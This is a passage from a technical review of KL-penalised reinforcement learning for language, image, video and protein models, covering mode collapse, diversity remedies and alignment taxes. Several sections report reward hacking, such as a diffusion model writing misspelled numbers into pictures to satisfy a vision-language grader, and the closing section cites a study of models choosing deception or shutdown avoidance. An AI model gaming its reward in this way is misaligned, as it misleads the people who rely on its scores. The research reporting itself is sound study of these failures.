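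MARA also removes the KL penalty's protection against errors in the reward model. Above the threshold, the bonus grows by β for every nat by which a response is less likely under the reference model, which cancels the KL penalty. If a reward model scores some gibberish above the threshold, the gibberish gets a larger bonus the less likely it is under the reference model. The method is therefore safer with an exact check than with a learned reward.

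### A network that cannot represent the target

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* offers a different explanation for tasks with right and wrong answers. At small β the target is close to the reference model restricted to correct answers, which can be very varied, but the network may be unable to represent it. Among the policies that it can represent, a more accurate one beats a less accurate one on the objective by

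difference in accuracy − β × difference in KL divergence

At β = 0.01, a gain of five percentage points in accuracy offsets 5 extra nats of KL divergence. A model can easily memorise one correct answer and be almost perfectly accurate, but producing all the correct answers in the right proportions is much harder because the probabilities at every token have to be consistent with each other.

The paper illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one. At β = 0.2, the best policy found puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone.

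The paper points out that the same restricted family contains policies much closer to the target. But the one that minimises KL(target, π) is correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference model. Accuracy and variety therefore conflict in this family. A transformer can attend to every earlier token, so its limitations are less severe and harder to identify.

Collapse also doesn't require a restricted network. In the paper, a policy whose last token could depend on both earlier ones was able to represent the target exactly, but gradient ascent from the reference model still made it collapse at small β.

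### Common answers get more practice

The way training proceeds can explain this. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy that chooses directly among a few answers and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. They show that

rate of change of log(π(a) / π(b)) = π(a) × A(a) − π(b) × A(b)

where A is an answer's reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose correct answers a and b start with probabilities 0.45 and 0.05, and one wrong answer has the other 0.50. Both correct answers have A = 0.5, but a's update is nine times as large because a is nine times as common. Solving the equation, the ratio of a to b rises from 9:1 to about 25:1 when the policy is 90% accurate, and to 80:1 at 99%. Nothing in the reward favours a.

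This result holds only if the objective is expected reward alone, although Sinha and colleagues say it holds regardless of KL regularisation. A KL penalty adds a term that pulls the ratio back towards 9:1, and in this simple setting enough training would restore it. But the pull is weak when β is small, and it too is multiplied by the answer's own probability. If b has become so rare that the program never samples it, the penalty can't bring it back.

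Chance can narrow the outputs further. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained small transformers to find paths through a graph. The variety of paths kept falling even after the models solved every training problem. Once every path is correct, the average update in their setup is zero, so sampling noise probably caused the decline. Paths that happen to come up more often get more reinforcement, while those that stop coming up get none. Wang and colleagues found that a KL penalty preserved variety but sometimes lowered accuracy.

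### What a stronger penalty buys

Measuring variety requires a rule for when two answers are different. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark in which a program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. The tasks include colouring graphs, solving algebra problems (MathIR) and choosing snack ingredients to meet nutritional targets (PantryPlan). The diversity score is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem give different solutions. An even split between two solutions scores 0.5 and a 9:1 split scores 0.18.

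For Qwen2.5-3B, training on correctness lowered diversity in 14 of 15 comparisons. Larger commercial models were also very repetitive. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured the graph correctly in all eight attempts at each of 128 problems, but produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about that model's training to show whether a KL penalty contributed to this.

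d'Aliberti and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with penalties from β = 0.001 to β = 0.3. The table compares the strongest penalty with ordinary training and with replay, their own remedy, which rehearses earlier solutions. "Solved" is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts. The shares for ordinary training come from separate runs, so the comparison with them is approximate.

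| Training | PantryPlan: diversity | PantryPlan: solved | MathIR: diversity | MathIR: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 53% | 0.00 | 46% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.93 | 83% | 0.10 | 21% |
| Replay | 0.56 | 80% | 0.04 | 82% |

On PantryPlan, the penalty kept the starting model's diversity of 0.91 and did not reduce the share of problems solved. Eight different attempts are more likely to include a success than eight near-copies. On MathIR, the model trained with the penalty solved less than half as many problems as with ordinary training and a quarter as many as with replay, and it gained little diversity.

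The target distribution may explain why the penalty limits accuracy much more in some cases than in others. With rewards of 0 and 1, β = 0.3 lets training multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most exp(1/0.3), or 28. That is plenty if the model is already accurate. But if it solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, its success rate rises to only 2.7%, which gives it a 20% chance of at least one success in eight attempts.

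The same β can therefore have a mild effect on one task and severely limit performance on another. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* suggests choosing a target accuracy and calculating β from it. A target of 90% requires β = 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and β = 0.46 if it is right half the time.

### Reweighting, matching and replay

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse-probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by that answer's share of the sampled group. If seven of eight samples give correct answer A and one gives correct answer B, their rewards rise from 1 to 1.14 and 8. The average across the eight samples is 2, so the update makes A less likely and B more likely. Without a KL penalty, training settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward, so equally good answers become equally likely.

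On HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers, models trained this way found 44%, 90% and 61% of the valid answers in three tasks, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for GRPO. Both methods used a KL penalty. The method depends on the same answer appearing more than once in a group of responses, and models trained with groups of four found only 18% of the valid answers in the first task. In free-form writing, where nearly every response is unique, the method would scale every reward by the same amount and change little.

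The results on molecules are harder to trust. In one drug-design task, Sinha and colleagues report that after 5,000 evaluations their method had found 1,478 good molecules and REINVENT, an established algorithm, had found only one. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold, it found 100 good molecules in about 1,430 evaluations. The large gain may therefore be largely due to a weak baseline.

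In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use distribution matching for reasoning. For each group of sampled responses, they calculate target probabilities in proportion to exp(reward/α), where α controls how sharply the target favours high rewards. They then add a term to the GRPO loss equal to the squared difference between these targets and the policy's relative probabilities for the same responses. On difficult optimisation problems written as text, this raised solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9% of a strong conventional solver's.

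Li and colleagues attribute collapse to minimising KL(π, target) and present their method as an approximation to minimising KL(target, π) instead. But the method uses a squared difference, which is the same in both directions, so its better solutions don't show that the direction caused the collapse. They are also only indirect evidence that solutions became more varied. *SAGE* keeps the KL penalty but changes the reference distribution to encourage underused lines of reasoning where several look plausible.

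Reweighting and matching can act only on answers that the current policy still samples. Replay saves one example of each correct solution the first time it appears and trains on the saved examples with equal weight, so it can still reinforce a solution that the policy has stopped producing. Averaged over ModeBench's five tasks, replay raised diversity by 0.32, compared with 0.23 for GAPO, which reweights answers by their frequency in the group, much as inverse-probability scaling does. GAPO did particularly well on PantryPlan, where it raised diversity by 0.65.

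Replay needs extra computation and a program that can tell solutions apart, and it can't preserve a solution that the policy never found. It can also improve accuracy more than variety. In a single run on MathIR, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 74% of problems with replay and none without it, but diversity with replay was only 0.02.

### When the answers are contested

Less varied outputs do little harm when the user needs only one valid answer, such as a graph colouring. They matter more on questions where people's values conflict, such as assisted dying, because the missing answer may be a view that many people hold. *Forty Shades of Blue* lists pluralistic perspectives among the uses that mode collapse damages.

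A small β turns a modest majority preference into near-certainty. Suppose 62% of people prefer one of two answers that the pretrained model gives equally often, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry reward gap of 0.5. At β = 0.1, the fine-tuned model gives the minority's answer in about 7 of 1,000 conversations. Users would see near-unanimity even though people are divided, and so would a researcher who sampled the model many times to gauge the range of opinion.

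The remedies for puzzles are hard to apply to questions on which people disagree. Giving every acceptable answer equal weight would treat a fringe position the same as a widely held one, and no program can check which positions are acceptable. Someone has to decide which views to include and in what proportions. A model can also represent disagreement by giving every user the same fair summary of the dispute. Its diversity score would be zero, but it would inform each user better than a model that picked a side at random.

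## Image, video and molecular generators

A language model computes the probability of every token it writes, and the KL penalty uses those probabilities. Image and video generators rarely provide a usable probability for a finished picture, so researchers apply the penalty to the steps that produce the picture.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an image over many small steps, often 40 or 50. At each step, a network uses the current noisy image and the prompt to compute the mean μ of the next, slightly cleaner image. The sampler then draws that image from a normal distribution with mean μ and a fixed standard deviation σ. Many sequences of intermediate images can end in the same picture. The picture's probability is the total over all of them, and no formula gives that total. A flow-matching model, the other common design, learns a velocity that moves noise towards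 an image, and its sampler usually follows the velocity without adding fresh noise.

### Each step as an action

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) and *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) independently avoided this problem by treating each step as an action. The state is the prompt and the current noisy image, the action is the next image, and the reward arrives only after the last step. Each action is drawn from a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to compute. Text generation has the same structure, with tokens as the actions.

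The KL divergence for one step also has an exact formula:

KL of one step = |μ − μ_ref|² / (2σ²)

To see why, take a single number x in the image, drawn from the policy. The log-ratio of the two densities is ((x − μ_ref)² − (x − μ)²) / (2σ²). On average, (x − μ)² equals σ² and (x − μ_ref)² equals σ² + (μ − μ_ref)², so the σ² terms cancel and the average log-ratio, which is the KL divergence, is (μ − μ_ref)² / (2σ²). The program can compute this directly, so it doesn't need the noisy estimates k1, k2 and k3 used in training language models.

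These differences add up over all the numbers in an image. If σ is 0.1 and the two means differ by 0.01 in each of 16,384 numbers, one step adds 82 nats to the KL, although each number has shifted by only a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. KL figures for images are therefore not comparable with those for text.

Fan and colleagues wanted to penalise the divergence between finished images, because the route to an image doesn't matter to the user. They could not compute it, but they proved that the sum over steps is an upper bound:

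KL(finished images) ≤ Σₜ average KL of step t

The sum equals the divergence between the two distributions over whole sequences of images. A finished image is one part of its sequence, and discarding the other parts cannot increase this divergence.

The bound can be loose, so the penalty discourages some changes that don't affect the distribution of finished images. Suppose an "image" is a single number that starts as noise with a variance of 1, and each of two steps adds fresh noise with a variance of 1. If the policy adds an extra 1 in the first step and subtracts it in the second, each step contributes 0.5 nats, for a sum of 1 nat, although the finished images have the same distribution as before. If the policy adds an extra 1 in both steps, the sum is still 1 nat, but the finished distributions have a KL divergence of 0.67 nats.

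DPOK also simplifies the gradient to save computation. Changing an early step affects which noisy images the later steps receive, and therefore their divergences from the pretrained model. Fan and colleagues leave this effect out of the gradient and report that training still works well. Many language-model programs omit the corresponding effect on later tokens.

### DPOK and DDPO

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model, to maximise ImageReward, a reward model trained on people's assessments of images. They gave the reward a weight of 10 and the penalty a weight of 0.01, equivalent to β = 0.001. In their main experiments they trained a separate model for each of four prompts, such as "A green colored rabbit" and "Four wolves in the park".

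"DPOK: Reinforcement Learning for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models" compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 images from the original model, weighted by reward, and used a KL penalty in both. Eight people compared sets of four images and on average preferred those from the reinforcement learning model, for both quality and match to the prompt. The supervised model often produced oversaturated colours.

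Fan and colleagues tested the penalty by training on the rabbit prompt with and without it. Reinforcement learning without the penalty could produce lurid colours and unnatural shapes, while the model trained with it scored well on both ImageReward and a separate predictor of aesthetic quality. In supervised fine-tuning, the penalty improved the aesthetic score but generally lowered ImageReward. They attribute the difference between the two methods to the samples, since supervised training applies the penalty only to a fixed set of old images. The evidence is thin, because this test used one prompt, 50 images per model and automatic scores.

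Before fine-tuning, the model tended to draw whiskey when given the prompt "Four roses", because a whiskey brand has that name. Fine-tuning on this prompt made it draw flowers and raised ImageReward from −0.52 to 1.12. Training on many prompts at once gave smaller gains. Over 183 varied prompts, ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.31 to 5.35.

Black and colleagues used no KL penalty in their algorithm, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). They cited Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty may be equivalent to early stopping, and picked by hand the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate. Their rewards included the file size of the compressed image, an aesthetic score, and how well a vision-language model's description of the image matched the prompt.

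The models found ways to score well on each of these. The model trained on the aesthetic predictor turned photographs into artistic drawings. The one trained for small files removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left, and the one trained for large files eventually produced only noise. The model trained on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals failed by learning to write the number into the picture. One image had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and the vision-language model accepted the caption.

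Black and colleagues also trained DDPO without a KL penalty on DPOK's four prompts, using the same base model and reward. DDPO beat DPOK's published scores on both ImageReward and aesthetic quality. The two implementations differed in other ways, including a learning rate 30 times as high for DDPO, so this result doesn't show that the penalty is useless. For the prompt about wolves, DDPO's aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations, so someone still had to decide when to stop training.

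### Learning from pairs of images

Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models in 2023, under the name Diffusion-DPO. DPO needs the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) for each of the two responses in a comparison, and for finished images this is unavailable. Diffusion-DPO replaces it with a quantity that any diffusion model can compute. It adds random noise to a finished image, asks the network to predict that noise, and measures the squared error. The log-ratio is then roughly proportional to

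error of the reference model − error of the policy

A model that assigns an image a higher probability tends to be better at removing noise from it. Suppose the reference model's denoising error is 0.50 on both images in a pair, and the policy's is 0.45 on the preferred image and 0.52 on the rejected one. The estimated log-ratios are proportional to 0.05 and −0.02, so the gap that enters the DPO loss is proportional to 0.07. Training adjusts the policy to widen this gap over many images and noise levels.

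This reduces the compute needed for training, since the program doesn't have to generate images or evaluate a reward. But as with text, the policy can lower the loss by getting worse at modeling both images, as long as it gets worse faster on the rejected one.

Later comparisons have not favoured offline DPO for images. In *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024), a flow-matching model tuned with DPO scored slightly worse than the untuned model on every measure, although DPO was given about as much computing time as the other methods. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO did better when its training images were regularly regenerated with the current model, which matches the results for text. Even then, DPO fell well short of reinforcement learning, and a very small β could make training collapse.

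### When the starting noise leaves a trace

The sum over steps has a subtler flaw. It compares two models that begin from the same starting noise. Fine-tuning can change where each starting noise leads, but not how often it comes up. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that the optimum is therefore

π*(noise, image) = π_ref(noise, image) × exp(r(image)/β) / Z(noise)

For text, a single number Z normalises the target distribution over all responses to a prompt. Here, each starting noise has its own Z, so the reward reweights images only relative to others that can be generated from the same noise.

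Suppose two starting noises are equally likely. The reference model turns the first into a good image 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, so half of its images are good. A good image has a reward of 2, a bad one has 0, and β is 1. The target distribution multiplies the odds of a good image by exp(2) ≈ 7.4, which gives 88% good images. The penalty summed over steps instead gives 98.5% for the first noise and 45% for the second, for an average of 72%. If each noise always led to the same image, as in a flow model without added noise, fine-tuning would change nothing.

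The bias disappears if the finished image carries no information about the starting noise. One can arrange this by adding a great deal of fresh noise early in the process. For a flow model, let s be the progress from pure noise (s = 0) to a finished image (s = 1). Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' "memoryless" schedule then sets

σ² = 2(1 − s)/s

The variance is 18 at s = 0.1, 2 at s = 0.5 and 0.22 at s = 0.9. It is infinite at the start, so the program shifts the schedule slightly. The velocity changes to compensate for the added noise, so the reference model still produces the same distribution of images. Other noisy schedules can also make the final image independent of the starting noise, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only this one lets the developer fine-tune with noise, then sample without it, and still get the target distribution. For diffusion models, this schedule matches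 the original DDPM sampling method. DPOK was formulated for that sampler, so the bias should matter less for DPOK than for flow models.

The Adjoint Matching training algorithm makes use of the differentiability of image reward models. It generates an image with the noisy schedule, computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the finished image, and carries that gradient back through the earlier steps using the reference model. It then uses ordinary least squares to train the policy so that its difference from the reference model at each step matches the resulting signal. PPO uses only the image's score, whereas this gradient shows which changes to the image would have raised the score.

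The training reward was ImageReward multiplied by a factor λ, which plays the role of 1/β. The table also includes DRaFT-1, which follows the reward's gradient and relies on early stopping. HPS v2 is a preference model that none of the methods trained on.

| Method | Match to prompt (ClipScore) | Preference (HPS v2) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| DPO | 27.77 | 17.30 | 54.11 |
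| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

At about the same preference score, Adjoint Matching kept considerably more diversity than DRaFT-1. It still lost a third of the untuned model's diversity at the larger λ, which is expected because the target distribution narrows as β falls. The table's measures are all automatic, so they don't show whether people would prefer the images.

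### Flow-GRPO

Liu and colleagues applied GRPO to flow models in 2025. GRPO requires varied samples for each prompt and a probability for each step, so they too added noise to the sampler. Their noise schedule has the same shape as the memoryless one but half the standard deviation. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' theorem implies that fine-tuning with this schedule does not optimize for exactly the target distribution when the developer later samples without noise.

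The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For each prompt, the program generated 24 images and compared their rewards. It used 10 denoising steps per image during training and 40 afterwards. Using fewer steps made training more than four times as fast. It also made the training images visibly worse, but they were still usable because GRPO relies only on which images in a group are better.

They used three rewards. The first, GenEval, uses an object detector to check whether an image has the requested objects, counts, colours and positions. The second measures how accurately the image spells a requested phrase. The third, PickScore, is a model of human preference. To detect reward hacking, they also scored images from a separate set of prompts on measures not used in training, including DeQA, which detects distortion and damaged texture.

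| Training | Score on the task | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% (GenEval), 59% (text), 21.72 (PickScore) | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 95% | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 95% | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text, no penalty | 93% | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text, KL penalty | 92% | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
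| PickScore, KL penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

On the first two tasks, the penalty barely reduced the task score and prevented most of the damage to image quality. An object detector doesn't measure whether a picture is attractive, so without a penalty nothing in the objective protected its appearance. Many developers drop the penalty in mathematics, where the reward is also verifiable, but a correct count of giraffes is only a small part of what people want from a picture of giraffes.

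Without a penalty, the images in the PickScore run converged on a single style, and different starting noises gave nearly identical pictures. The penalty, with β = 0.01, preserved the variety. The quality scores showed no problem in the run without a penalty, perhaps because they overlap with PickScore. A loss of variety is easy to miss, since an average score for individual images doesn't measure how similar they are to each other.

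Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because the penalised runs eventually reached the same reward with better images. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' results, which compared runs at the same KL divergence instead of the same proxy reward. Their penalised runs earned more proxy reward at a given divergence, so a penalised run can reach a given proxy reward while staying closer to the reference model. On their curves, that could mean a better true reward. Both results support using the penalty when the developer needs a particular task score and can train for longer.

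Counting also improved for numbers outside the training prompts. A model trained to draw two, three or four objects drew the right number 48% of the time when asked for five or six, up from 13%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts still led to reward hacking despite the penalty.

### Later work on images and video

Reward hacking in image generators now has familiar signs. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes scores that keep rising late in training while artifacts appear and colours become oversaturated. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found unrealistic images full of artifacts across a wide range of rewards, so the problem isn't confined to one bad reward model. *TAGRPO* (2026) reports a similar problem in video, where training an image-to-video model on a single preference model made the videos abnormally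 bright and high in contrast. Its method includes a KL term, which evidently doesn't rule out such shifts, presumably because a bright, high-contrast video is still plausible.

Researchers disagree about how to handle the penalty. *GARDO* (2025) argues that a fixed penalty slows learning by pulling the policy back towards a reference model that is usually mediocre at the task, and that it discourages the policy from finding new kinds of good images. GARDO instead uses estimated uncertainty to decide how much of the training to penalise. This is a step towards a penalty that is stronger where the reward is less reliable, which the standard objective lacks.

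*KVPO* (2026), a method for long videos, keeps the penalty and adds two other safeguards. It combines separate rewards for visual quality, motion and match to the text, and it skips an update if none of the new candidates beats the current video. *Geo-Align* (2026) trains a video model to follow a given camera path and drops the penalty so the model can explore paths unlike those in its data. Its reward combines several measures, including camera rotation and movement.

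Two papers from late 2026 also do without the KL penalty. *iADD* (2026) compared its own method, which has no KL term, with a DPOK-style penalty, measuring diversity at a fixed reward and reward at a fixed diversity. The penalty reduced reward hacking but did not match the new method. Comparing at a fixed reward is fairer than comparing final scores, though researchers have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. *JKO-GRPO* (2026), which trains robot controllers built on flow matching, sets the KL coefficient β to zero and instead restrains each update using transport distance, a measure of how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. KL-based updates only reweight actions that the old policy already produces, whereas transport-based updates can shift those actions to nearby new ones.

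### Proteins: a calculation in place of taste

The goal in protein design doesn't depend on human preferences. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and inverse folding searches for a sequence that will fold into a desired shape. In *ProteinZero*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models that generate such sequences one amino acid at a time, so their KL penalty works as it does for text. The reference model was trained on known proteins and their structures, so staying close to it helps keep the designs similar to real proteins.

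The reward has two parts. For the first, a fast structure predictor called ESMFold estimates how a sequence will fold, and a program measures how well the result matches the desired shape. The second estimates stability. It asks how much more probable an inverse-folding model considers the sequence when it sees the shape than when it doesn't, and compares this with the natural protein:

score = log p(sequence | shape) − log p(sequence)

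predicted energy change = −0.593 × (score of the design − score of the natural protein)

The predicted change is in kilocalories per mole, and a negative value means a more stable protein. A design that scores 5 nats higher than the natural protein therefore has a predicted change of −3.0. These predictions correlate with laboratory measurements at about 0.6. The combined reward is 26 to 87 times as fast to compute as slower alternatives, which cuts training time from months to days.

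Both parts are predictions, so a policy can exploit them as it can exploit a model of human preference. Sequence Tutor's molecule generator had earlier exploited computed rewards by writing long chains of carbon. The stability reward also comes from the same kind of model as the prior. If such models wrongly favour some pattern of amino acids in a given shape, the reward encourages that pattern and the KL penalty may do little to oppose it.

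Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made the protein models converge on a narrow set of sequences. That is a serious defect here, because laboratories want many different candidates in case some fail. They therefore minimise a loss with three parts:

loss = reinforcement-learning loss + α_KL × KL(π, π_ref) − α_div × D

D measures the variety within a batch. The program represents each sequence by a vector from the network's last layer, computes the cosine similarity of every pair, and subtracts the average from 1. If three sequences have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, D is 0.2. The KL term favours sequences that are likely under the reference model, and the last term favours sequences that differ from each other. Wang and colleagues also tried adding diversity to the reward, but this often made training unstable.

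ProteinZero reduced the share of designs that failed computational tests by 36% to 48% compared with three established models, and more than 90% of its designs passed across a variety of shapes. To guard against overfitting to ESMFold, Wang and colleagues also checked the designs with AlphaFold 3, another structure predictor, and with two programs that estimate energy from physical models. These checks make it less likely that the policy merely exploited one predictor's errors, but only laboratory experiments can show whether the proteins fold. In earlier work they cite, 70% to 80% of computationally designed proteins failed because they misfolded or were unstable.

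## What the pretrained prior keeps: skills, biases and values

A pretrained model can translate French and answer questions about a passage. It also repeats popular misconceptions and, according to Korbak's thesis, sometimes insults people or reveals private addresses. The KL penalty depends only on probabilities, so it discourages changes to useful and harmful behaviour alike.

### Skills that the penalty did not save

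In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found that preference training made GPT-3 worse at several standard language tasks, a loss they called an alignment tax. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when each prompt included a few solved examples.

| Task | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
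|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The PPO runs had a KL penalty towards the supervised model, yet they lost up to a quarter of the supervised model's score. The last column shows the remedy, which adds a third term to the objective:

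average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref) + γ × average of log π(pretraining text)

While PPO trains the policy on prompts from customers, the extra term keeps training it to predict text from the pretraining corpus. With γ = 27.8, this recovered most of the losses and hardly changed how much labelers liked the responses, but it doubled the training time.

A simpler remedy would be to increase β. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference model. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the default, the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

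This is probably because the two terms are computed on different text. The pretraining term covers the whole corpus, while the KL penalty compares the models only on the policy's responses to the training prompts. Requests to answer a question from a given passage made up only 2.6% of the prompts in the reward model's dataset, so a policy can stay close to GPT-3 on typical requests while getting worse at reading comprehension.

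Mixing in pretraining data did not remove the need for the KL penalty. Human ratings were still poor when the penalty's coefficient β was 0 or 2, and were best when it was around 0.01 to 0.02.

### Forgetting and distance

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give KL divergence a larger role. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on the same prompts. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on unrelated tests, such as general knowledge and programming for the language models.

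At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with GRPO forgot much less than those trained with supervised learning. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp loss of older skills.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version that they could train to completion. They taught a small network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further only on whether a digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. Many policies are fully correct on this task, and some are much further from the original network than others. Forgetting of the clothing task followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence on the digit task, whichever training method they used. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while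 the size of the change in the network's weights explained at most 58%.

Supervised training on the set of correct labels calculated to be closest to the original network caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the distribution the model learns and not from the method itself. On the chemistry task, training on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO. Reinforcement learning probably stays close to the original model because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives.

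Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient methods converge to the correct policy with the smallest KL(π, π_ref). Their proof assumes that training is a series of exact projections. Sinha and colleagues showed by calculation that ordinary gradient steps need not reach that policy, because they make the more common of two correct answers even more common.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO moved the model less and caused less forgetting than supervised training, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52. A linear fit with that correlation explains 27% of the variation.

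The best predictor of forgetting in *RL's Razor* was KL(π_ref, π), the opposite direction to the usual penalty, although KL(π, π_ref) did nearly as well in the toy task (93%). InstructGPT is a counterexample to the rule that reinforcement learning forgets little, since PPO with a KL penalty reduced reading comprehension far more than supervised training had. A small KL divergence on the new task is a good sign that older skills have survived, but developers still need to test those skills.

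### Falsehoods and stereotypes

Mixing in pretraining data restored some of GPT-3's faults along with its skills. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. The table shows the share of answers that an automatic judge rated both true and informative.

| Parameters | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19% | 52% | 29% |
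| 6 billion | 19% | 57% | 46% |
| 175 billion | 25% | 75% | 69% |

Adding pretraining data to PPO also returns the model to GPT-3's score on a test of gender stereotypes. The test measures how evenly a model divides its probability between paired sentences, such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that he had completed the repair" and the same sentence with "she". An even split scores 1. The largest GPT-3 scored 0.74, PPO scored 0.62, and PPO with pretraining data scored 0.74, so preference training did not reduce measured bias. The test counts confidence in either sentence as bias, so PPO's lower score may reflect greater certainty in general rather than stronger stereotypes.

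The KL penalty is larger for removing a common fault than a rare one. If the reference model shows a behaviour with probability p, a policy that never shows it but keeps the relative probabilities of all other responses has a KL divergence of log(1/(1 − p)) from the reference model. Removing an insult that appears in 1% of responses gives a divergence of 0.01 nats, while removing a misconception that appears in 80% of answers to a question gives 1.6 nats. At InstructGPT's default β of 0.02, the penalty for removing the misconception is 0.03 units of reward. If the reward model can detect the error, the difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers can easily exceed this penalty, which is consistent with the large gains on TruthfulQA.

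The faults most likely to survive are those that don't lower the reward model's score. If it scores the "he" and "she" sentences equally, the target distribution keeps the reference model's odds between them at every β. The same is true of a falsehood that labelers believe. A weaker KL penalty would not help in either case, because correcting the fault doesn't raise the reward.

### Training the prior on preferences

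One way to avoid inheriting faults is to change the pretrained model. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch, using automatic scores for offensive language, personal information or badly formatted Python code. Their most successful method, conditional training, puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence or line of code according to its score. The model learns to predict all of the text, and the developer puts the "good" marker at the start of the prompt when generating. The model therefore learns from bad text without imitating it by default. This method is literally conditioning, and it uses neither a KL penalty nor a search for high rewards.

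The average toxicity score of the model's text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Removing bad documents from the corpus also worked well, but it reduced the models' general abilities on two of the three tasks.

Korbak and colleagues then compared training with feedback throughout to ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback for the last half of training, and 0.0023 for the last tenth. Models trained with feedback throughout were also harder to attack. On this task, an automated attacker needed ten rounds to do as much damage to them as it did to a fine-tuned model in one.

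The fine-tuned models saw fewer scored documents, so the comparison does not separate the effect of early feedback from that of more feedback. It also leaves out the standard method, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which Korbak and colleagues tried but dropped because their results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The study therefore supports changing the prior, but it can't show that doing so beats well-tuned RLHF.

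In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it acts as one. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. In some runs, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and acted well, or acted badly. They then asked the models two-choice questions about topics such as deception and avoiding shutdown. The first column covers scenarios like those in the documents, and the second covers scenarios they had written no documents about.

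| Pretraining data | Harmful choices, familiar scenarios | Harmful choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
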